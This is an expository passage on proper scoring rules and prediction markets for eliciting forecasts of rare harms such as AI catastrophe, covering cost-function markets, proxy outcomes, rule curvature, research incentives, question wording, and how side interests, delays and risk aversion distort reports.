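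This freedom lets us set each stake to the logarithm of the forecaster's probability for that outcome. The forecaster from the previous section gave 0.3% to a catastrophe by 2030, 1.7% to one between 2030 and 2050, and 98% to neither, so her stakes are −5.81, −4.07 and −0.02. The exponentials of these stakes add to 1, so the price is zero and her score is the stake on whichever outcome occurs.

### Markets that run on a cost function

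Robin Hanson's market scoring rule extends the menu from a single forecaster to a sequence of them, each starting from the bet the last one chose. Anyone may replace the current report with her own. She then receives the score of her report and pays the score of the one she replaced. Under a logarithmic rule with scale b, if she moves the probability of the outcome that then occurs from p to p′, she receives a net b·ln(p′/p). The score she pays does not depend on her report, so she still does best to report her belief if she cares only about this trade. If she expects to trade again, she may do better by first misleading the others.

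The same market can run on contracts. Let xⱼ be the number of contracts on outcome j that traders hold, and define the cost function

C(x) = b·ln(Σⱼ e^(xⱼ/b))

A trader who changes the totals from x to x′ pays C(x′) − C(x). The price of a contract on outcome i is the slope of C with respect to xᵢ, which is e^(xᵢ/b) divided by the sum of these terms over all outcomes. These prices are positive and add up to 1, so they can serve as the market's probabilities. C is the conjugate of b times the logarithmic generator.

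*Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) works through an example with b = 1, in which traders bet on whether a hurricane will reach Florida. The price of "yes" starts at 0.50. One trader buys a "yes" contract for 0.62, which moves the price to 0.73, and another buys two more for about 1.73, which moves it to 0.95. A third trader thinks this price is too high and buys one "no" contract for 0.08, which lowers the price of "yes" to 0.88. The market's sponsor has now collected 2.43. If the hurricane reaches Florida, the sponsor owes 3 and loses 0.57. If it doesn't, the sponsor owes 1 and gains 1.43.

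The sponsor's loss is limited however many people trade, because each trader pays off the one before. If outcome i occurs, the sponsor pays out xᵢ, having collected C(x) − C(0). C(x) is a maximum over lists of probabilities, so it is at least as large as the value for the list that gives outcome i probability 1. That value is xᵢ, because the logarithmic generator is zero at certainty. The loss is therefore at most C(0), which is b·ln n for n outcomes, or 0.69b for a yes-or-no question. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) reaches the same figure by treating the worst case as an optimisation problem. In *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning*, Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026) state the bound for any cost function that is a conjugate and note that it follows from the conjugate's defining inequality alone.

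Hanson advises a market's sponsor to open at her own probability, which minimises her expected loss. For a rare event, that means opening well below 50%. Say she believes 2%, the median LEAP answer for a catastrophe by 2050, and sets b at $1,000. If traders become certain of the right answer before the market closes, she loses $20 when there is no catastrophe and $3,912 when there is one. By her own probabilities, her expected loss is $98, which is b times the entropy of her opening report, as in Hanson's general formula. Her worst-case loss is far more than the $693 she would have risked by opening at 50%.

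Suppose a trader believes 10%. To move the price there from 2%, she buys 1,695 contracts for $85. She gains $1,609 if the catastrophe happens and someone pays her, and her expected profit is $84. In general, the expected profit is b times the relative entropy between her belief and the old price, so b sets how many dollars the sponsor pays per unit of information. The forum post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests choosing b by how important the question is. A larger b also makes prices move less with each trade. Nueve and colleagues propose letting a learning algorithm shift weight between several cost functions as trading goes on, so the sponsor doesn't have to fix this trade-off in advance. They show that the loss stays bounded, but their evidence on the mechanism's performance comes from simulations.

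This connection extends beyond Hanson's formula. Abernethy and colleagues start from conditions that a reasonable market should meet. Splitting a purchase into parts should not change its total cost. Prices should always exist, buying a contract should never lower its price, nobody should be able to lock in a profit, and traders should be able to move prices as close as they like to any belief. From these conditions they prove that the market must charge according to a convex cost function and, given a technical condition, that this function is the conjugate of a strictly convex one. For contracts on a complete set of outcomes, that strictly convex function is the generator of a proper scoring rule. An organiser who chooses a market with these properties is therefore, in effect, choosing a generator.

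Suppose someone bets on an AI catastrophe given rapid progress, with the bet called off if progress is slow. Hanson proves that, under the logarithmic rule, such a bet leaves the market's probability of rapid progress unchanged, and that no other rule guarantees this when there are three or more outcomes. An expert on catastrophe could therefore correct the conditional estimate without changing the probability of rapid progress set by an expert on that question.

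Most of the large prediction markets of 2026 do not use a market scoring rule. Wang and Yu list Polymarket, the leader in global volume, among the platforms that match buyers with sellers through an order book. A trader there needs somebody to take the other side, and that is a serious obstacle when only a few dozen people have an informed view. A market scoring rule works with a single participant. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes it as acting like a simple scoring rule when the market is thin and like an automated market maker when it is busy. In either case, the sponsor must eventually settle the contracts on something.

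### Paying on something other than the outcome

In the formula x·y − G*(x), the outcome appears only once, multiplied by the stake. Suppose the organiser cannot observe y and pays on some other quantity z instead, so that the forecaster receives x·z − G*(x). This substitute, or proxy outcome, need not be 0 or 1. Let m be the value the forecaster expects z to have on average, given everything she knows. Her expected payment is then

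x·m − G*(x)

which is the height, above the point m, of the tangent at her report. The proof in the previous section showed that this is highest when the report equals m, provided m lies between 0 and 1.

Honesty is still her best choice if m, her expectation of the proxy, equals her probability for the event, and under a strictly proper rule it is the only best choice. Otherwise she does best to report m, and the rule elicits that expectation as reliably as it would have elicited her probability.

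The argument holds even if the proxy is very noisy. Take the forecaster who believes 10%, with her Brier stake of −0.8 and price of 0.01. Suppose the organiser will pay on a number she thinks equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. She will score −0.05 or −0.13, an average of −0.09. Payment on the event itself would have given her −0.01 nine times out of ten and −0.81 otherwise, which also averages −0.09. The proxy makes her income steadier without changing her incentive. Only the proxy's expected value matters, so it doesn't even have to be correlated with the outcome, given what she knows.

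For the same reason, a reputable proxy can still fail. Suppose the organiser pays on the average forecast that a panel of experts will give next year. Our forecaster believes 10% but expects the panel to say 4%. Her best report is 4%, and reporting 10% would cost her an expected 36 cents in the dollar version of the Brier rule. This problem remains even if the panel is right on average over many questions. She may have seen test results that the panel has not, in which case her probability differs from the panel's answer because she knows more, and the payment gives her a reason to leave that knowledge out. The condition has to hold given the forecaster's own information, and an organiser cannot confirm that from the proxy's track record alone.

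Any gap between m and the true belief shifts the report by the same amount. This matters most for small probabilities. A proxy that runs one percentage point too high turns an honest 50% into 51%, a minor error, but it turns the median LEAP expert's 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030 into 1.3%, more than four times as high. Noisy indicators and random audits can be made to satisfy the condition if the organiser knows how they err, and peers' forecasts can too under stronger assumptions. For rare events, though, the corrections must be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point.

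The organiser also has to keep the score linear in z when z can take values other than 0 and 1. The squared score −(z − q)² also works, because it differs from x·z − G*(x) only by a term that the report does not affect. Abernethy and colleagues extend the principle to contracts that pay any bounded amount, whose prices represent the traders' expectation of the payoff. An organiser could use such a contract to elicit the expected share of a population that an accident would kill, without asking for a full distribution.

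Other measures of closeness elicit something other than the mean. Frongillo (2013) opens the dissertation *Eliciting Private Information from Selfish Agents* with a parable about the head of a weather service who pays her stations a bonus when their rainfall forecast is within 0.1 inches of the truth. The stations respond by reporting the single most likely amount, and some forecast that rain is certain but that the amount will be zero. When she bases the bonus on relative error instead, stations forecast no rain but almost two inches of rainfall. Squared error fixes both problems because the best report under it is the mean.

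Linearity also assumes that the forecaster takes z as given. If the panel reads her report before it answers, then m depends on q, and she can raise her score by moving the panel's answer in the direction she has bet on. In the example above, she has sold 0.8 contracts, so each percentage point by which she lowers the panel's answer adds 0.008 to her score, or 80 cents in the dollar version. That is more than twice what she would have lost by reporting her true 10% when she expected the panel to say 4%.

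## Choosing a rule when the probabilities are small

A strictly proper rule guarantees that the honest report has the highest expected payment, but the margin can be tiny. Suppose a forecaster believes a harm has a 0.1% chance of happening but reports 1%, ten times too high. Under the Brier rule, her regret is (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. On a $1,000 scale, ten times the scale used so far, that is 8 cents, which is probably too little to make anyone think longer about a question.

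### What a tenfold error costs

Under the logarithmic rule, the same misreport has a regret of about 0.0067, which we can compare only with regrets for other errors under that rule. Someone who believes 50% and reports 50.9% is also off by 0.9 percentage points. Her regret under the Brier rule is the same 8 cents, but under the logarithmic rule it is 0.00016, about a fortieth of the regret for the error at 0.1%.

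The logarithmic score measures how fast a bettor's wealth grows if she splits all her money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to her forecast (Tammet, Järv and Draheim 2026, *Every pooling rule has its world*). Over 100 independent events that each have a 0.1% chance, a bettor who forecast 1% would typically end up with about half as much money as one who forecast 0.1%.

If the forecaster believes the probability is 1% and reports 0.1%, the Brier regret is again 8 cents, but the logarithmic regret is about 0.014, twice as much as for the opposite error. The bettor who made this mistake 100 times would typically end up with a quarter of what she could have had.

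These averages combine two very different outcomes. If the event happens, the Brier rule pays $19.90 for a report of 1% and $2.00 for a report of 0.1%. If it doesn't happen, the two payments differ by 10 cents. Under the logarithmic rule, the scores are −4.6 and −6.9 if the event happens, and both are within about 0.01 of zero if it doesn't. With either rule, the forecaster gets a result they could learn from only about once in a thousand questions, which is also why a calibration test at this level needs thousands of answers.

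How much weight small probabilities deserve is a value judgement, and the economist Reinhard Selten thought the logarithmic rule gives them too much. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* quotes his complaint that the rule implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously", and that it treats giving probability zero to something merely very improbable as unforgivable. For AI catastrophes, the first implication seems right to accept, since a policymaker should care a great deal whether the chance is 0.1% or 1%. The second causes trouble in practice, because a single forecast that gives probability zero to what then happens makes the average logarithmic score infinitely bad. In a contest to forecast solar flares, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better average Brier score than Trinity College Dublin but an infinitely bad average logarithmic score.

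### A rule as a collection of yes-or-no bets

In the previous section, a forecaster under the Brier rule sold contracts one after another, each for slightly less than the last. We can also treat every contract as a separate bet with its own fixed price t. A forecaster who reports q accepts the contracts priced below q and declines the rest, so her payment is

S(q, y) = S(0, y) + ∫ (y − t)·G''(t) dt, for t from 0 to q

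Here y − t is the profit on one contract bought at price t, and G''(t) dt is the number of contracts on offer at prices between t and t + dt. As found earlier, a small increase in the report q changes the payment at the rate (y − q)·G''(q), whether y is 0 or 1, and the formula adds up these changes. For the logarithmic rule, the sum has to start from another report, such as 50%, because S(0, 1) is infinite.

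Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of such bets, and that any mixture with non-negative weights is proper. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the mixture formula back to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and credit Schervish with seeing that each bet represents somebody's decision. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares the result to the way a Fourier transform builds a function out of simple waves.

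Tammet and colleagues give an example of such a decision. A system can send an AI's answer to a human reviewer or release it unchecked. If a review costs 20% of the loss that a faulty answer would cause, the system should send the answer for review whenever the probability of a fault is above 20%. For a user whose review costs only 1% of the loss, the threshold is 1%. The price t of a contract is the threshold at which one such user switches from releasing the answer to reviewing it, and the curvature G''(t) is the weight the scoring rule gives to that user.

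This gives a new way to read regret. For a forecaster who believes p and reports q, it equals

∫ |t − p|·G''(t) dt, for t between p and q

because a misreport changes only the bets priced between the belief and the report. Reporting 1% instead of 0.1% misleads nobody whose threshold is 5% or 50%. The Brier rule has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so it puts only 0.9% of its contracts in the range that matters here. The logarithmic rule has a curvature of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50%, 101 at 1% and 1,001 at 0.1%. It offers as many contracts between 0.1% and 1% as between 50% and 91%.

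Accuracy, the share of forecasts that fell on the right side of 50%, is at the other extreme. It amounts to a single bet priced at 50%. Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three machine-learning conferences whose 2024 papers they surveyed.

For each bet in the mixture, the organiser needs to know only whether the forecaster's probability is above the threshold, which is a simpler question than asking for the probability itself. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this fact to estimate a classifier's average score from yes-or-no answers alone. An organiser could do the same with an expert by drawing a threshold at random, asking whether the expert's probability is higher, and settling that one bet. If every threshold from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the expected payment follows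 the Brier rule. But only one draw in a hundred would then fall below 1%, so for rare harms the organiser should draw low thresholds more often.

### Putting the curvature where a decision turns

Suppose a company has decided not to release a model if the chance of a serious accident is above 1%. It wants forecasters to take particular care around that number, so it should offer more contracts there. Its budget limits how many. A contract priced at t earns the forecaster 1 − t if the event happens and costs her t if it does not. If the best and worst payments may differ by at most $1,000 whichever way the event turns out, then

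∫ (1 − t)·G''(t) dt ≤ 1,000 and ∫ t·G''(t) dt ≤ 1,000

with both sums running over all prices from 0 to 1. The Brier rule on the $1,000 scale uses up both limits exactly. Near a price of 1%, the limit for the case in which the event happens is much the tighter of the two.

The company could spend the entire budget on one threshold by offering 1,010 $1 contracts at 1 cent each. A forecaster who believes 0.1% but claims her probability is above the 1% limit would then expect to lose $9.09, over a hundred times her regret under the Brier rule. But this rule is not strictly proper, and the company would learn only whether her probability is above or below 1%.

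A compromise is to spend half the budget on the Brier rule and half on 500 contracts at prices spread evenly from 0.5% to 1.5%. The combined rule is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 0.1% but reports 1% has a regret of $1.67. One who believes 2% but reports 0.5%, which would wrongly clear the model for release, has a regret of $5.11, compared with 23 cents under the full Brier rule.

This weakens the incentives everywhere else. Someone who believes 30% and reports 40% has a regret of $5 instead of $10, and someone who believes 0.1% and reports 0.4% has a regret of less than half a cent. If the company later lowers its limit to 0.1%, it will have collected its old forecasts under a rule that gave people little incentive to report accurately in that range.

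Flores and colleagues go further and drop all the thresholds outside a chosen interval. They were responding to a complaint in medicine that the Brier score averages over thresholds no doctor would use; the plausible range for ordering a biopsy, for example, might be 5% to 20%. Their versions of the Brier and logarithmic scores move any forecast outside the interval to its nearest end. This is reasonable for comparing existing forecasts, but if the scores determine payment, a forecaster whose probability lies outside the interval can report any other number on the same side of it and be paid the same.

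An organiser who doesn't know who will rely on the forecasts has a reason to spread the curvature widely. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that forecasts optimised for a single rule, such as Brier, can serve some decision-makers worse than the event's average frequency would have. The error from the start of this section shows how. A forecaster who says 1% every time, when the right figure is 0.1%, loses almost nothing under the Brier rule, but a user who ought to act only above 0.5% will act, and waste money, every time.

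### Paying for research on a fixed budget

An honest forecaster may still know very little. Her incentive to investigate is the increase in score she expects from doing so, which depends on the curvature of the rule's expected score function around her current estimate.

Suppose a forecaster's starting estimate is 1%. A week of testing has a 1 in 11 chance of raising it to 10%, and would otherwise lower it to 0.1%. If the best and worst payments differ by $1,000, doing the testing raises her expected payment under the Brier rule by 81 cents. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule that maximizes this gain when every payment must stay within fixed bounds. Its generator is a V with the tip at the forecaster's starting estimate, so here the rule is the single-threshold bet described above, with its threshold at 1%. Under this rule, the testing would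 raise her expected payment by $8.26.

That is ten times as much, but still little for a week's work. The V also rewards her only for finding out which side of 1% the truth is on. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule restores the incentive to report the exact number, while barely reducing the reward for effort. The organiser does need to know the starting estimate to put the tip of the V in the right place. Without that knowledge, the Brier rule is a defensible choice in the worst case, because no other rule can guarantee more than 32 times what it guarantees, though that bound leaves room for a much better one.

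*Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) limits only an honest forecaster's expected payment and leaves individual payments unlimited. The best rule for a known situation is again a V at the starting estimate, but a much steeper one. With expected payments between $0 and $1,000, it would raise our forecaster's expected payment by $826. But if she reports anything below 1% and the event happens, she owes $99,000. For rare harms, the choice between limiting expected payments and limiting actual ones changes the apparent strength of the incentive a hundredfold, and an organiser who can't collect fines has to use the weaker version.

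Research often comes in small steps. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, whose work forms a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, study a forecaster who can toss a biased coin as often as she likes, at a cost of c per toss, before she states the probability of heads. A developer who runs automated trials to see how often a model misbehaves is in a similar position. After n tosses, one more raises her expected score by about p(1 − p)·G''(p)/(2n²). She stops when this falls below c, so the number of tosses is roughly

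n ≈ √( p(1 − p)·G''(p) / 2c )

Under the logarithmic rule, p(1 − p)·G''(p) equals 1 for every p, so she runs the same number of trials whatever the true rate. Under the Brier rule, she runs fewer as the rate approaches zero. If she would run 100,000 trials for a rate of 50%, she would run only about 6,300 for a rate of 0.1%, and would see the misbehaviour about six times. With a less familiar rule, which scores a report q as −√((1 − q)/q) if the event happens and −√(q/(1 − q)) if it does not, she would run about 400,000 trials for the same 0.1% rate. This rule's penalty for giving a low probability to an event that happens is even harsher than the logarithmic rule's, with a report of 0.1% scoring −31.6.

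For this kind of learning, Chen and Yu prove that, of all smooth rules within their limit on expected payments, the logarithmic rule maximises the smallest gain from one more toss. If the organiser knows only that each new piece of evidence will move the estimate by some minimum amount, whatever its current value, the Brier rule is best. Tossing a coin is the better model of testing for rare failures, because one more clean trial hardly changes an estimate that is already near zero.

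Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg also rank rules by overall precision, and the rules differ little on that measure. For squared error, where 1 is the best possible result, the Brier rule gets 0.946, the logarithmic rule 0.990 and the square-root rule 0.997. But the ranking weights all coins from 0 to 100% equally, so coins below 1% make up only a hundredth of it. For someone who studies rare harms, the formula for n is more informative than the ranking.

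### How to cap a logarithmic score

Most of these arguments favour the logarithmic rule for small probabilities, but its losses have no limit. Capping the loss would fix this, but it would give some forecasters a reason to report zero when they believe the probability is higher. Suppose the organiser sets the lowest possible score at −6.9, the score for a report of 0.1% when the event happens. A forecaster who reports zero then risks no more than one who reports 0.1%, and she scores slightly better if the event does not happen. Someone who believes the probability is 0.2% has an expected score of −0.0144 if she reports it honestly and −0.0138 if she reports zero. Everyone whose belief is below about 0.27% does best to report zero, including people whose honest reports would never have reached the cap.

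The minimum permitted report described earlier avoids this because it fixes both payments for anyone whose probability is below the minimum. Pruss shows that a repair of this kind is always available, since any schedule of payments made if the event happens can be completed into a proper rule, as long as the payment never falls as the report rises. The payment made if the event does not happen must then be constant wherever the first payment is constant, and the obvious repair violates this condition.

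The lowest permitted report also affects how much incentive a given budget provides. If reports are limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%, and the best and worst payments differ by $1,000, the forecaster who believes 0.1% and reports 1% has a regret of 98 cents. If the organiser lowers the minimum to one in a million, with a matching limit at the top, the regret falls to 49 cents, because the same $1,000 must cover a much wider range of scores.

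Limiting the total score causes a similar problem. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) warns that if an organiser adds up a forecaster's scores on several tasks and then cuts the total off at zero and at the budget, the result may not be proper, even if each score is. A forecaster who expects a total below zero loses nothing by gambling on extreme reports.

### Percentages, odds and wording

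All these calculations assume that the forecaster has a definite belief, such as 0.1%, and only needs an incentive to report it. But when probabilities are small, people's answers depend heavily on how the organiser asks the question. In a survey of the general public that accompanied the 2022 existential-risk tournament, respondents who gave percentages had a median estimate of about 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing some unlikely events of known frequency for comparison, and their median was about 1 in 15 million.

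No choice of scoring rule could produce a change of that size. If people believe the lower number, answering 5% has a Brier regret of $2.50 on the $1,000 scale. It seems more likely that most respondents had no settled belief at this level of precision and were influenced by the form. A percentage box makes 1% look small, while a list of rare accidents makes one in a million look ordinary. The second format changed both the units and the comparisons, so the gap does not show which mattered more. It also does not show that the lower answer is closer to the truth, since lightning strikes and similar accidents have long records, and listing them may pull people towards small numbers for an event that has none.

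Wording affects experts too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified that this would result from human inability to control advanced AI systems. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. A different random group answered each version, so individual researchers were not necessarily incoherent, but the more specific wording seems to have brought a particular story to mind and made it more believable.

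A forecaster's best report can also depend on how the answer format and the scoring rule interact. Suppose a form accepts only whole percentages and the forecaster believes 0.1%. Her best answer is 0% under the Brier rule but 1% under the logarithmic rule, since a report of 0% risks an infinite loss. If two groups with this belief were scored under different rules, the organiser would see a difference between their answers that exists only because of the form. A form that accepts "1 in 1,000" avoids this. For questions about rare harms, it also makes sense to give random halves of the panel different formats, because a large gap between their answers would be a warning that the payment is rewarding people for reporting beliefs they don't have.

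The table compares the main options for a yes-or-no event when the best and worst payments may differ by at most $1,000.

| Rule | Regret from reporting 1% when believing 0.1% | Regret from reporting 0.1% when believing 1% | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | $0.08 | $0.08 | Most probabilities are above about 5%, or users have many different thresholds |
| Logarithmic, reports limited to 0.1%–99.9% | $0.98 | $2.04 | Ratios between small probabilities matter, or forecasters learn from repeated trials |
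| Half Brier, half bets priced from 0.5% to 1.5% | $1.67 | $0.67 | A decision turns near 1%, but the organiser also wants an exact number |
| Single bet priced at 1% | $9.09 for any report above 1% | None, since the bet is fair at 1% | Only the side of the limit matters, or the aim is to reward one round of research that starts from 1% |

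## When forecasters have more at stake than the payment

So far we have assumed that the forecaster cares only about her expected payment, values a dollar equally whether or not the event happens, and doesn't affect the world by answering. Company staff and outside experts asked about AI risk rarely meet all three conditions. When a condition fails, we can usually work out in which direction the reported probability shifts and by how much. The shift is often larger than the probability being estimated.

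### Money that changes value with the event

Suppose a dollar keeps only a fraction L of its value if the event happens. To a forecaster who believes p, a report of q is then worth

L·p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0)

Dividing this by Lp + 1 − p, which doesn't depend on q, turns it into the expected score of somebody whose belief is

Lp / (Lp + 1 − p)

She should report this probability under any strictly proper rule, whatever its generator. This amounts to multiplying her odds by L. If she believes 10% and L is 0.1, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 90, and she reports 1.1%. If L is zero, as in the extinction example from the first section, she reports zero.

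Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2025) gives a more ordinary case. A manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and will pay her for the forecast when the quarter ends. She can collect only if the firm survives, so she does best to report a probability of zero.

L can also be greater than 1. Take an employee with $1 million, mostly in her company's shares, who would have $100,000 left after a serious AI accident. If the value she places on an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her wealth, a common assumption in economics, then L is 10 and she will report 53% when she believes 10%. Overstating the risk works as insurance, because it raises her payment if the accident happens, when she values money more. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, point out that stakes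 in the event distort the report only if the value the expert places on an extra dollar changes with her wealth. If it doesn't, her shares add an amount to her fortune that her report can't affect.

An organiser who knew L could correct the reported odds by dividing them by L. But bets on the event alone are not enough to infer L. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well and they can spend it together, the same choice implies a 10% chance. Savage knew of this problem and wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that he was "willing to live with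 it until something better comes along".

Some decision theorists consider the ambiguity harmless because either reading predicts the same bets. Tsakas (2022) replies in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that people who ask experts for probabilities usually want them to make their own decisions. A regulator who asks about AI accidents, for example, has no interest in how the expert would bet.

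Tsakas's remedy is to ask about the treatment instead of the recovery. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. The organiser asks his wife how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he does not, and pays her for accuracy on whichever question applies. Once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which pill he took, so she can answer both questions honestly. Say she answers 80% and 40%. These must average to the known 50%, so she must give recovery a 25% chance overall. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.2 × 25%, or 5%. Since he had a 50% chance of getting the placebo, she must believe he would have a 10% chance of recovering without the drug.

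Instead of a drug, the organiser can use evidence that has a known chance of being worthless, such as a safety report that is equally likely to come from a real test or a random generator. The method has two weaknesses for the harms that matter most here. It pays out when the event has happened, so money must still be worth something then. It is also sensitive to rounding when probabilities are small. If the wife had believed 1%, and thought the drug would raise that to 4%, her honest answers would have been 80% and 49.2%. Rounding the second answer to 49% would imply a belief of 1.3%, and rounding it to 50% would imply zero.

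### Payments that arrive late

Delay alone does not distort a report. If every payment arrives in 2050, the forecaster discounts all of them equally, and multiplying a proper rule by a positive constant leaves it proper. Lehmann notes that the same is true if the payment might not be made, as long as the chance of that doesn't depend on the outcome. The incentive does become weaker, since at a 5% discount rate, $1,000 in 24 years is worth $310 today.

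The distortion appears when forecasters are paid sooner for one outcome than for the other. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" at any moment but "no" only at the end. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a leading forecaster on a question about antitrust lawsuits against technology companies. A "yes" would earn him many points, while a "no" was likely to come only after five years, when he expected to no longer care about his score. For him, L was far above 1. Even for a patient forecaster who expects payment in 2036 if the event happens and in 2050 otherwise, a 5% discount rate makes L about 2, so she reports 3.9% when she believes 2%.

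Some platforms built a similar bias into their scores. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open and other platforms using the same software averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the life of each question, so a question that closed early counted as much as one that ran to its end. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and no chance afterwards, and the question stays open for a year unless the event happens. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens and a twenty-sixth of it if not, so L is 26 and the best opening report is 74%. Platforms can remove the bias by weighting each day by its share of the planned duration, however soon the question closes. An organiser who pays money can likewise hold all payments until the deadline.

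Neither step helps if the event would make money worthless, but paying in advance can. The organiser pays S(q, 1) immediately, then pays the difference S(q, 0) − S(q, 1) at the deadline if the event hasn't happened. In the dollar version of the Brier rule, a report of 10% earns $19 now and $80 later, while a report of zero earns nothing now and $100 later. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% values the 10% report at 19 + 0.9 × 80 = $91 and the zero report at $90, just as under the ordinary rule, and nobody has to pay her after a catastrophe. Private bets about the end of the world use the same idea. The sceptic pays at once, and the worried party repays with interest if the world hasn't ended by the agreed date.

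This is only a partial remedy, because the organiser has to match the forecaster's own interest rate. If she values a dollar promised for later, with interest, at D dollars today, her best report is 1 − D(1 − p). If the organiser adds 4% interest a year for four years and she would have wanted 5%, D is 0.962. She then reports 4% when she believes 0.3%, the median LEAP answer for a catastrophe by 2030. A forecaster who doubts that the organiser will still exist in four years also overstates the risk, because she too values the later payment less.

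### Other reasons to move the number

So far only the event has affected the forecaster's other interests. Often the report itself does. An employee may expect a high estimate to annoy her manager, hurt the share price or embarrass colleagues she likes. Suppose each unit of reported probability costs her b dollars, and she is paid by the Brier rule on a scale of K dollars. She maximises

−K(q − p)² − b·q

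and the best report is

q = p − b/(2K)

At K = $10,000, a cost of $20 per percentage point makes b equal to $2,000, and she lowers her report by ten percentage points, so a belief of 10% becomes a report of zero. Someone with the same belief who wants to raise the alarm, and values each extra point at $20, reports 20%. The shift is the same size for every belief, so it is proportionally largest for small probabilities. A forecaster who believes 1% reports zero once the cost reaches $2 per point.

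The payments needed to outweigh a financial interest would be very large. An employee who holds $1 million in shares might think that each extra percentage point in her published estimate would lower their value by a tenth of a percent, or $1,000. Keeping her estimate within one percentage point of her true belief would then take a K of $5 million.

The effect of the choice of rule depends on the direction of the pressure. For any smooth generator G, measured in dollars, the best report satisfies (p − q)·G''(q) = b, so the side interest moves the report least where the curvature G'' is high. The table compares the Brier rule with the logarithmic rule limited to reports between 0.1% and 99.9%. Under each rule, the best and worst payments differ by $10,000 and the side interest is $20 per point.

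| Belief | Pressure | Report under Brier | Report under logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Downward | 0% | 0.4% |
| 10% | Downward | 0% | 4.3% |
| 1% | Upward | 11% | 30% |
| 10% | Upward | 20% | 44% |

The logarithmic rule resists understatement well because its curvature grows as the report approaches zero, but it resists exaggeration less well than the Brier rule because its curvature falls as the report rises. The logarithmic rule would therefore be better for company staff under pressure to reassure, and the Brier rule for campaigners, though an organiser with both groups on one panel would have trouble justifying scoring them differently.

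Reducing b is cheaper than raising K. The organiser can choose forecasters with no shares and no career in the industry, though she then loses what insiders know, or she can keep individual answers anonymous. She can also try to measure the effect by splitting a panel in half at random and paying each half at a different scale. Under the Brier rule, doubling K halves the shift. If staff paid at $10,000 report 5% on average and those paid at $20,000 report 10%, the shift in the second group is five points and the average belief is 15%. This method fails once people report zero, and for rare harms a small shift is enough to bring them there.

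Some experts care more about what the organiser will do with their answer than about their own gain. Lehmann treats such advisers as a separate problem because they may give whatever answer leads to the decision they favour. Sempere and Lawsen mention Ebola forecasts, where the number that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate one. Similarly, someone who believes that AI has a 2% chance of killing billions could decide that saying 20% would save more lives, and no ordinary payment would outweigh that reason.

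### Risk aversion and lottery tickets

A forecaster with no outside interests may still dislike gambling. Low-probability reports are gambles. A report of 10%, for example, pays either $99 or $19, while a report of 50% pays $75 for certain. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that, under mild conditions, a risk-averse forecaster moves her report on a yes-or-no question towards 50%. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* describes a 1970 analysis by Winkler and Murphy, in which a forecaster who enjoys risk moves away from 50% and gives very sharp reports.

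For the logarithmic rule there is an exact formula. Let b now be the number of dollars per unit of score, and let α measure the forecaster's aversion to risk, assumed to be the same at every level of wealth. Her best report is

q = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(1 + αb)))

If αb is 1, the odds she reports are the square root of the odds she believes, so a belief of 10% becomes a report of 25%, and 0.3% becomes 5.2%. This is an extreme case, because if b is $1,000, she would pay $434 to avoid a coin toss that would win or lose her $1,000. Someone who would pay only $50 to avoid the same toss has an αb of 0.1, and reports 11.9% when she believes 10%, and 0.5% when she believes 0.3%.

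With several outcomes, risk aversion moves the whole list of reported probabilities closer to uniform. If αb is 1, the forecaster from the second section who believed 0.3%, 1.7% and 98% reports 4.7%, 11.1% and 84.2%.

In this formula, lowering b brings the report closer to the belief. Kadane and colleagues show more generally that the distortion disappears as payments approach zero, provided the forecaster has no other stakes. But smaller payments give side interests more influence, so reducing one error increases the other. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller also warn that smaller payments do not help if the forecaster's risk aversion applies to proportional gains and losses in the payment, because the distortion is then the same at any scale.

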